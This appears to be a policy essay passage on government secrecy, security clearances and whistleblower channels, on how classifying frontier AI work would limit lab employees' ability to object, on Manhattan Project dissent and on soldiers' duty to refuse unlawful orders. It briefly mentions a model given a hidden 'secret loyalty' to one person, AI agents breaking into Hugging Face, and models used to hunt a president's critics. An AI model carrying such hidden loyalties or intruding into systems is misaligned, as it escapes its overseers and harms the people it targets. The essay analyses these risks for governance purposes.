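One argument for secrecy is that leaks can endanger people who help an intelligence service and discourage others from helping. A foreign agent can be killed if an enemy identifies her. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA when the government sued Snepp, testified that several sources had stopped working with the agency over six to nine months, and that foreign services had questioned whether to keep sharing information. The Supreme Court added that a former officer who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its broader knowledge, would have recognised as dangerous.

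Turner's evidence is weaker when applied to Snepp's book alone, because he was describing the effect of several books. Justice John Paul Stevens also suggested in dissent that foreign services might have been reacting to disclosures of information that was actually classified. The majority answered that allies need to know in advance that someone will check manuscripts. That is a reasonable argument for having reviewers, but it doesn't establish how much they should be allowed to remove.

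Even conscientious officials make mistakes, and a single mistake can expose a secret. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret that should be kept, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. The chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A mistaken refusal usually does less damage, because managers can give the task to someone else.

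If each of the 1,000 officials must first persuade a reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance of a wrongful disclosure falls to about 10 percent. This is the best argument for making officials complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee before they go to the press. It holds only if the reviewer is independent of the people the complaint is about and officials can complain without losing their careers.

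### What can a court do about a lost clearance?

The government can end a career in secret work without prosecuting anyone. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base in Washington state where the Navy repaired nuclear-armed submarines. Every job there required a clearance. The Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not declared, and then dismissed him because it had no other job to give him.

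In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. An official deciding whether to grant one is predicting how a person will behave, and may refuse for reasons other than her conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun thought outsiders could not sensibly review such a prediction. The Merit Systems Protection Board may therefore ask only whether the agency actually denied the clearance, whether the job required it and whether the agency followed its procedures.

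In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), written for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher objected that officials cite *Egan* to support almost unlimited presidential power, although the case began as a question about what Congress had meant in a statute. Justice Blackmun wrote in *Egan* that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress may be able to allow more judicial review.

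The federal appeals court in Washington has nevertheless extended *Egan* to constitutional claims. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then dismissed him. Lee alleged that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. Judge Gregory Katsas (2024) held for the court that *Egan* barred his claims, so no judge would decide whether his allegations were true.

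Courts can still examine an agency's methods, such as whether its questions to staff violate their constitutional rights. They can also hear a claim that a colleague triggered the investigation by knowingly making a false report. But if an agency follows the usual steps and cites an official's debts or a failed polygraph, she will find it very hard to prove in court that the agency was punishing her for objecting.

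Losing a clearance has effects well beyond one employer, because most private companies that do secret work need cleared staff too. Curlee gives the example of Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957 during a purge of gay federal employees. He was then shut out of the defence industry that employed people in his field, and waited 52 years for an apology.

### The Zaid case

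Since 2025 the White House has revoked the security clearances of named individuals. Curlee reports that an order on Donald Trump's first day back in office stripped 50 people of their clearances, and that a memorandum that March named 15 more. One of the 15 was Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for over two decades and represented whistleblowers, including the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

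Agencies normally give people written reasons, a chance to respond and an appeal before a clearance revocation becomes final. They gave Zaid none of these, according to *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Amir Ali found that the government revoked Zaid's clearance only because he had worked for clients who opposed the government. He ruled that *Egan* did not bar the case, because Zaid was objecting to the lack of any individual assessment and not to the result of one.

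Revoking a lawyer's clearance also hurts clients, who cannot safely discuss a secret programme with a lawyer who has no access to it. Zaid lost access even to a complaint he had helped a whistleblower file, and he turned away new clients. Judge Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against him, but left agencies free to revoke his clearance again through the ordinary process and for other reasons. The government restored the clearance in January 2026.

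The government appealed. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026) reported that the government's brief argued that the Constitution lets the executive decide who has access to secrets, and that judges may not second-guess its decisions. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges questioned how far this power goes, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. One question was whether a president could restrict access for a group he dislikes.

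Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* reported that the third judge, Neomi Rao, asked what would happen if a president cancelled the executive orders setting out the usual process and then decided an individual case himself. Zaid's lawyer answered that courts could still examine how the president had made the decision. But Rao had found a weak point in Zaid's case, because most of the procedures he relied on come from presidents and agencies, not from Congress. If he wins on those procedures, the next administration might just rewrite them before acting. A ruling based on the First Amendment would protect people better.

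The appeal was still pending in late August. Curlee calls Zaid's case "the case that went well" because he got his clearance back after ten months and had lawyers with the means to fight. Few government analysts could afford a similar legal fight.

### How a lawful complaint travels

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that her office is using an AI model to search intercepted messages for the president's critics. The programme is classified, so she cannot tell a reporter, but the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a way to report it to Congress.

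1. She reports what the statute calls an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity but not a disagreement about policy. She can go to the NSA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, or to the one for all the intelligence agencies. She has to use secure channels.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the agency or to the Director of National Intelligence.
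3. That official has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she can approach the committees herself. She must first notify the agency's head, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on how to contact them securely.

The official a whistleblower accuses may control when the complaint reaches Congress and what instructions the whistleblower receives. A whistleblower complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, in May 2025, but senior members of Congress did not see the complaint until February 2026. Gabbard's office denied obstructing it. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and an inspector general who expects to be dismissed may hesitate to call a complaint credible.

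Congress may do little even if a complaint reaches it. Its intelligence committees can hold hearings and cut off funding, but the president's party may control them, and their members generally aren't allowed to reveal secrets either. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not tell them that it was collecting records of nearly all their phone calls under that law.

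Federal law forbids the agency to dismiss the analyst or revoke her clearance as punishment for using this channel. Congress extended the protection to contractors' employees in 2018. She can appeal within her agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. She cannot ask a court to restore a clearance that her agency revoked in reprisal. The statute leaves enforcement to the president, even if she reported a search for his critics that he ordered himself.

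A divided appeals court recently required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let intelligence officers who lost their jobs over diversity assignments appeal their dismissals. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

### Drake, Snowden and the Ukraine complaint

| | Route | Personal cost | What changed |
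|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake | Inspector general, congressional investigators, then a reporter | Lost his career; one year's probation | The NSA dropped the programme he criticised, for several reasons |
| Edward Snowden | Journalists | Exile in Russia; faces charges under sections 793 and 798 | Congress ended bulk collection of phone records |
| Ukraine whistleblower, 2019 | Inspector general, then Congress | Public attacks by the president | The president released military aid; the House impeached him |

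Drake, a senior NSA official, thought the agency was wasting more than a billion dollars on a surveillance system and ignoring a cheaper one that protected Americans' privacy better. He helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a complaint by former colleagues, and the resulting report supported much of their criticism. But the report was secret, and Drake eventually gave the *Baltimore Sun* information that he said was unclassified. In 2010 prosecutors brought ten charges against him, five of them for keeping national defence documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, a minor offence. By then he had spent years under investigation, lost his job and gone to work in an Apple shop.

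Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, cited Drake's treatment as a reason to avoid the official channels. He also had less protection than an NSA employee, because the rules against reprisal did not yet cover most intelligence contractors. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge number of documents. An appeals court later ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, which Drake's complaint and Wyden's warning had not stopped, and Congress ended it in 2015.

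But Snowden took far more than he needed to expose the phone records. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the roughly 1.5 million documents he removed had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that he had done great damage. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because much of the evidence for the damage is secret, and the committee had itself overseen the programmes he exposed. When Snowden published a memoir without prepublication review, the government used the *Snepp* precedent to win a judgment for more than $5 million of his earnings.

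The 2019 whistleblower reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, while the White House was withholding military aid. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not send it to Congress within seven days because Justice Department lawyers advised him that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed. The White House released the aid two days later, though senators from both parties had also been demanding its release. Congress received the complaint itself two weeks after that.

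This complaint worked without an illegal leak, and a whistleblower the government never officially named caused more trouble for a president than most public resignations do. But its success depended on Atkinson finding a way around Maguire and on the opposing party controlling the House. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

These cases are also the famous ones. When an agency quietly corrects a problem after a complaint, the outcome usually stays classified, so outsiders can't tell how often the official channels succeed.

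## How would classifying frontier AI work change lab employees' freedom to object?

Most frontier lab employees work without a security clearance, so the secrecy rules that bind an NSA analyst do not apply to them. That would change if the government classified their work. How much freedom they lost would depend on how much of the work became secret and whether another lab could still hire them.

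### Four arrangements

The government can run a lab's ordinary commercial model on its own classified networks, as Google agreed to allow in 2026. A lab can also keep a cleared team, a small group with security clearances that adapts models for secret customers while everyone else does unclassified work. Neither arrangement affects most of the staff. The government could go further and classify a lab's core research, meaning the methods it uses to train new models, or merge the labs into a single project under government control.

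Suppose a White House office is using a lab's model to look for grounds to prosecute the president's critics. The table shows what a researcher could do about it under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What she can see | Whom she may tell | Can she quit for a rival? | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on classified networks | Odd requests to the lab, but not what the office does with the model | Colleagues, managers, the board and regulators, within the company's confidentiality rules | Yes, at once | Her job and unvested shares |
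| Cleared team | Some of the actual use | Cleared people who need to know, an inspector general, the right committees of Congress | Yes, for unclassified work | Her clearance too, and prison if she tells anyone else |
| Classified core research | Her own compartment of the research | The same people | Only a lab with secret research of its own, if the government clears her for it | The clearance she needs to practise her speciality |
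| Single government project | Her own compartment of a larger project | The same people | No rival exists | Her career in frontier AI |

A researcher on the cleared team has the best chance of noticing misuse, because she may repair the model when it fails and work beside the people who use it. But she can't warn the colleagues who trained it, and she can tell her chief executive only if he has a clearance and needs to know. The company might therefore keep supplying the model in good faith while one of its employees knows it is being misused. She can still easily leave the team by asking to return to the lab's ordinary work, and her lifelong duty of secrecy covers what she saw, not her general skills.

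If the government classified training methods, much of what a researcher knows would be secret, and she could not use it at a university or an uncleared startup. Staff could still publish a letter like "Pacing the Frontier", but they could not describe the results that had alarmed them. METR's evaluators would need clearances to check those results themselves.

Many staff might never get a security clearance. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) suggest expanding a scheme that lets US national laboratories give foreigners limited access to secret work. Researchers whose jobs depended on this special permission would have a strong reason not to annoy the people who grant it.

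### How could the government classify a lab's research?

Frontier AI work would usually become classified through a government contract. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so they can't classify a training method that a lab invents with its own money. If the lab develops the method for an agency, the contract can make it secret. The lab then needs a company clearance and must follow the government's security rules for contractors, which require it to watch for insider threats and report damaging information about cleared employees, such as heavy debts. A manager could abuse the reporting requirement to get rid of an employee who objects to the work.

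A lab can decline such a contract, as Anthropic declined the Pentagon's terms. The president might then try to compel the lab under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Act also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Read literally, the Act would let the government reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice.

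Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, count the Act among the most promising powers the government already has. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more doubtful, because Congress wrote the Act to increase supplies, not to restrict research. Both views can be right, since an order to deliver a model is much closer to the Act's purpose than an order to keep an algorithm secret.

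Invention secrecy orders can cover private research, but only through patent applications. Under a 1951 law, an agency can ask the patent office to seal an application and can renew the order every year. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent rights, be fined or go to jail, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. The office can't seal a lab's methods if the lab keeps them as trade secrets and never applies for a patent.

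Atomic energy law is far more sweeping because it makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, think the rule could already cover a model's answers if they explained how to build a nuclear weapon. It might also cover the weights of a downloadable model (the numbers that training produces), because nobody can reliably filter what such a model reveals. An aggressive official could then argue that everyone who handles those weights needs a clearance.

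The born-secret rule covers only atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy, so it would not apply to a better way to train a language model. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, listed ten ways the US government might control AI for national security and thought this rule was the least likely. Mark and Scher conclude that the government has "no standing authority" to classify AI research in general, so Congress would have to create one.

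Even then, courts might stop the government from enforcing it. They rarely allow a prior restraint, an order against publishing something, unless publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Only one court has ruled directly on born-secret information. In 1979, a judge barred *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had based on interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger would justify such an order. They wrote before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and a judge would have more evidence today.

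The government can silence people much more easily if they have promised to keep quiet, as Frank Snepp's case showed. A government that wants secrecy may therefore prefer having lab staff sign agreements to asking Congress for a new law. Harris and Harris propose an executive order that would certify private background checks and let labs hire and dismiss people based on them, partly to prevent wrongful dismissal lawsuits. Staff could then lose their jobs on security grounds even if their work was unclassified. However, an executive order alone probably could not override state employment law.

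### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

The closest precedent for a secret AGI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted on strict compartmentalisation, and many workers did not know what they were making.

Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, which draws on the project's official history. They usually just reprimanded the person responsible and mentioned the Espionage Act. The history attributes the project's secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. Leaders who wanted to hide a misuse of AI from the public could not count on as much goodwill from their staff.

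Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the intelligence chief had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

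Rotblat's exit could not encourage anyone else to leave, because his colleagues thought he was going home for family reasons. He later listed the reasons that colleagues with doubts gave for staying: curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the hope of saving American lives, and fear for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms.

Rotblat's account may oversimplify why he left. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a biographer's argument that the British pushed him out because Groves distrusted the foreign scientists in their team. Rotblat did not publish his version until 1985. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat* says the United States kept him out of the country until 1964 because he had been accused of spying.

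Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected from within instead. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, before using it on Japan. The scientists feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that countries needed to prevent a nuclear arms race. James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away.

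Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read the Franck Report. His advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it repeated that recommendation on 21 June after a panel of senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Franck's group therefore lost partly because other scientists disagreed, not just because of secrecy.

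Leo Szilard, another member of the group, then wrote a petition to President Truman. An early version asked him not to use the bomb in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. To win more support, Szilard revised the petition to ask only that Truman publish his surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed this version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July, a day after the first nuclear test.

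The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how little chance Szilard's petition had of reaching Truman. Officers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped people from circulating it because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked a colleague out of collecting signatures. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. One of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

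At most about 150 people, or roughly 0.1 percent of the workforce, signed any version of the petition. That share is weak evidence of how many would have objected, since few employees knew enough to be asked. Few signatories worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get a clearance and others did not want to.

Rotblat's departure, the Franck Report and the petition did not change how the United States used the bomb. But Franck and Szilard asked their leaders to reconsider without refusing to work, so the Manhattan Project does not show whether a strike at Los Alamos would have succeeded. Groves evidently thought he needed people he distrusted. In November 1946 he told the head of the new civilian atomic agency that he had cleared some scientists despite doubts about their loyalty, because their knowledge was vital. He added that he now saw no reason the agency could not get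 rid of them.

The scientists had more success after Hiroshima, when they could talk about the bomb in public. On 3 October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let the military keep control of atomic research and set long prison terms and fines of up to $100,000 for breaking its security rules. Its House sponsor allowed one day of hearings. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested, and some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. They got a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified.

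Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill, and on 1 August 1946 he signed the McMahon Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the scientists much of the credit, though the League of Women Voters and a large union federation supported them too. The scientists had also wanted open research, but the act kept the wartime controls on information and gave the secrets a legal name, "Restricted Data", as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains.

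Their campaign shaped how the country governed atomic energy for decades, but it came too late to affect the decision Szilard cared about most. Employees who discovered a plan to use AI to steal an election would have the same problem if they could speak only after the plan became public.

### The case for secrecy

Szilard had himself done more than almost anyone to introduce secrecy into nuclear physics. In 1940 he and other physicists withheld several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got their own graphite measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never got enough of it.

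Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this history in Situational Awareness (2024) to argue that labs must guard their work far more closely. A finished model is a large file, and a country that copies it gets the result of billions of dollars of work. He thought stolen training methods could help China as much as a tenfold increase in its computing power. If China stole a model able to do AI research, he argued, it could catch up at once, leaving the United States no time to make its own models safe. He thought security measures that slowed American labs by 10 percent would be worth it if they preserved most of the country's lead.

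He expected that researchers would have to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Harris and Harris would also have them hand over personal phones and laptops for review. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, the two concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, which together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model, had gone unfixed for months. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the sources are anonymous.

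Employees who spoke out helped to make the case for classification. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. Harris and Harris relied on lab staff who described weaknesses to them, and similar conversations about a classified project could be crimes. Harris and Harris call for strong protection for researchers who contradict their managers, but only for those who take their concerns to the project's leaders, which would not help if the leaders were responsible for any misuse.

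### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race to build AGI, but he wrote in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that he had changed his mind. He expected that in a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He also expected company leaders to tell the president early on. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, he argued, but one who was already in on the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

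Kokotajlo thinks that China would find out about classified AI work anyway. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress, but Stalin learned about it from his spies. Kokotajlo would have labs publish what their best internal models can do, give thousands of outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticise the company's safety case in public without asking permission.

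His argument is weaker for training methods than for uses. Nuclear secrecy may still have been useful even though Soviet spies obtained some secrets, and in AI even a few months' delay could matter. But the public can know who may use a model and what the rules forbid without seeing its weights or algorithms. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* notes that the American government has long published technical thresholds in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods secret.

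A law could keep model weights and the most valuable methods secret while leaving an engineer free to reveal that someone had removed a safeguard. This would be harder for intelligence operations, because describing how an agency uses a model may expose its targets.

Giving security clearances to a small team, rather than classifying the whole lab, might also be enough to stop most theft. Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most lab work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Aschenbrenner himself thought that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

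### What happens to exit when there is one employer?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that merging all the labs would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. The merged project's leaders could more easily give a model a secret loyalty, meaning hidden training to serve a particular person, because no rival's experts would be looking for one. The security benefits are uncertain, since a single project is easier to guard but more tempting to attack. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

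A merger would also make it much more expensive to quit. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and a rival lab offers her $480,000. Leaving would cost her $20,000 a year. If the government project were the only place doing frontier work, her best alternative might be an ordinary programming job at $200,000, and leaving would cost her $300,000 a year. Her manager would know this, so her threat to resign would be much less credible. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project, but they could do so only if startups still had frontier work to offer.

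If the labs were merged into one project, more people might also have to refuse a request to block it. Suppose three labs each have four employees who can remove a safeguard, and any one of them can do it alone. A chief executive who wants the safeguard removed at his own lab fails if those four refuse. The head of a merged project could ask all twelve, so all twelve would have to refuse. Merging the labs makes less difference to an agency that wants to misuse a model, because it can already ask each lab in turn.

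Mass refusal would do more damage to a single project if it did happen. Other companies took over the work after Google left Project Maven, but a single project would have no competitor to do so. It would also struggle to hire replacements, because nearly every experienced frontier researcher in the country would already work for it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a project without domestic rivals could also pause at a danger threshold without a less careful American company overtaking it. But mass refusal would be less likely with a single employer, since each person would have more to lose by joining.

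### Inspectors, Congress and other remedies

Cleared inspectors could replace some of the scrutiny that a lab now gets from journalists, customers and rivals. They would need access to the models, their training records and logs of who used them, and enough expertise to understand them. They would also need an employer that the project's leaders could not pressure. Inspectors general do not meet that requirement because the president can dismiss them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, might be a better employer because the president cannot dismiss its head, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

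Staff could also report misuse to Congress. Federal law already protects most contractors' employees who tell a member of Congress about an abuse of authority connected with their contract. But the law doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies, and it doesn't let anyone reveal secrets to a member who isn't entitled to them. It protects reports of a danger to the public only when the danger is "substantial and specific". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

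A lab researcher who has never worked in government may not know which congressional committee to approach or how to reach it securely. Congress could name a committee in advance and require the project to tell every employee how to contact it. Members from both parties should receive each complaint, because a chairman from the president's party might prefer to ignore it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. A colleague could present the case to keep the objector anonymous, though on a team of ten everybody may guess who complained. Any member of the technical staff could also briefly halt a training run, and would need approval from increasingly senior people to extend the halt. This would solve part of Granovetter's problem by letting one person refuse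 without waiting for others. But the power to halt training suits accidents better than misuse, because officials who want to use an existing model against the president's critics don't need a new training run.

Forethought raises an objection that applies to all these remedies. A project's leaders can abandon checks and balances once they have enough power, whereas a lab with competitors has to keep answering to its customers and staff. The government could preserve some of that pressure by maintaining at least two labs and letting researchers keep their clearances when they move between them. It could still classify the weights and the most valuable methods at every lab.

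## When must soldiers refuse an order, and do they?

A soldier on a secret AI project usually cannot resign, while a researcher could, even if that ended her career. The soldier has to work out for herself which orders she must obey and which are so plainly criminal that she must refuse them.

### The law of disobedience

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law for American troops. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints the code's articles on disobedience. Article 90 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison, or death in wartime. According to Lawfare, the officer must have directed the command at that particular soldier. Under Article 92, disobeying other lawful orders carries up to six months in prison, and disobeying general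 regulations carries up to two years.

Article 94 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice is the biggest obstacle to collective refusal. Soldiers commit mutiny if they refuse orders together and intend to override lawful military authority, and the maximum penalty is death. A soldier who knows of a mutiny and does not report it also commits a crime. A soldier who asks her colleagues whether they would join her in refusing may therefore give each of them a legal reason to report her. Soldiers who together refuse to commit murder are not mutineers, because nobody has lawful authority to order a murder. But if it is unclear whether an order is lawful, soldiers who refuse it may not find out whether a judge agrees with them until their trial.

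These articles punish disobedience only when the order is lawful. C.A.A.F. (2010), the highest military court, described a lawful order as one that comes from someone with the authority to give it, tells the soldier to do or not do something specific, and relates to a military duty. Courts may presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". A soldier's conscience or religion does not excuse disobedience. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a peacekeeping mission because he believed the order was illegal. A court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest military court upheld his conviction in 2001.

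The law protects soldiers who obey more than soldiers who refuse. A soldier who commits a crime on orders has a defence unless she knew the order was unlawful, or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an order is unlawful, but the illegality is not obvious. If she refuses, she has a 30 percent chance of having committed a crime that carries up to five years in prison. If she obeys, she probably has a defence even if the order turns out to be unlawful, so she would obey if she thought only of herself.

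A manifestly unlawful order reverses that calculation, because obeying it leaves her without a defence. But Lawfare notes that the code contains no separate crime of failing to disobey. The threat of punishment therefore depends on how strong the law against the act itself is. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on orders is guilty of murder, but an analyst who obeys an order to compile a list of the president's critics has much less to fear from prosecutors.

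### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said his captain had ordered them to kill everyone there, but the captain denied it. In 1971 a court martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. War on the Rocks quotes the court's reasoning that even "the most ignorant person in the United States Army in Vietnam" would have known that an order to kill people who could not defend themselves was illegal.

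Calley received a life sentence, but officials reduced it, and he spent only about three years in confinement, mostly in his own quarters. No court convicted anyone else of the killings. Soldiers who remember this may conclude that obeying a criminal order is safer in practice than the law suggests.

Several of Calley's men refused to shoot, but he and others kept killing without them. A few refusals could not stop the massacre because it takes very few people to kill unarmed villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the people he was trying to evacuate. His radio reports also helped bring about an order to stop the killing. Unlike the men who only refused to shoot, Thompson succeeded because he intervened and told superiors who had the power to end it.

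### Shooting prisoners and patrolling a city

Suppose an officer orders a sergeant to shoot three bound prisoners. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", and gives killing defenceless captives as an example, so the sergeant doesn't need a lawyer to know she must refuse. She does not break Article 90 by refusing, but she is guilty of murder if she obeys. She may still fear what the officer will do to her on the spot.

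The manual's other example is firing on shipwrecked people. On 2 September 2025, during a campaign against boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs, American forces reportedly carried out a second strike that killed survivors clinging to wreckage. The administration defended the strike as lawful. Officials can dispute even a textbook example by contesting the facts or which legal category applies.

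Now suppose the sergeant belongs to the National Guard and receives an order to go to Los Angeles, where protesters are confronting immigration agents. She also receives a signed opinion from a government lawyer that the deployment is lawful. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army to enforce the law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act allows such use when the president "considers" that rebellion or obstruction has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. The sergeant cannot know whether a court would accept the president's judgement, and the manual allows her to presume that the order is lawful.

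After such a deployment in California in June 2025, a federal judge ruled within days that Trump had unlawfully taken control of the state's Guard, but an appeals court let him keep control. In December the Supreme Court ruled against the administration in a similar case from Illinois, and Trump then withdrew hundreds of troops from three states. Michigan Public (2026) reported that those states' Democratic attorneys general credited their lawsuits for the withdrawal. A sergeant who refused in June would have risked a court martial, and the courts took six months to clarify whether such a deployment was lawful.

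A deployment that is unlawful stays unlawful when a government lawyer signs an opinion approving it, but the opinion gives soldiers who obey a stronger defense, because it is harder to argue that an ordinary person should have known better than the lawyer. Leaders who want to misuse the military therefore have a reason to find compliant lawyers. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

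Even during a deployment of doubtful legality, some orders are clearly illegal. Federal law forbids officers to station troops at a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States, and the penalty is up to five years in prison. A sergeant who cannot judge whether her deployment to Los Angeles is legal can still refuse to guard a polling place there. If she is unsure about an order, she can ask for it in writing and consult a military lawyer or one of the outside lawyers that The Orders Project finds for troops. She can also object in advance, because under the rules for courts-martial, saying that she will disobey an order to be carried out later does not count as disobeying it.

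### Why soldiers may not strike or simply resign

A 1978 federal law forbids American troops to strike or to join a union that bargains over their conditions of service. Recruits usually commit to eight years, part of that time in the reserves, and leaving early without permission is a crime. Officers can offer to resign, but their service may refuse, particularly if they still owe years in return for training. Conscientious objectors must oppose all war, so a soldier who objects only to patrolling Los Angeles does not qualify.

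These rules exist partly because a country needs its soldiers most when they have the strongest reasons to leave. They also protect civilian rule, because if armed units could refuse to serve until the government changed its policy, elected leaders would need the army's consent to govern. That is a good reason to limit refusal to illegal orders, but soldiers still need a way to tell which orders are illegal.

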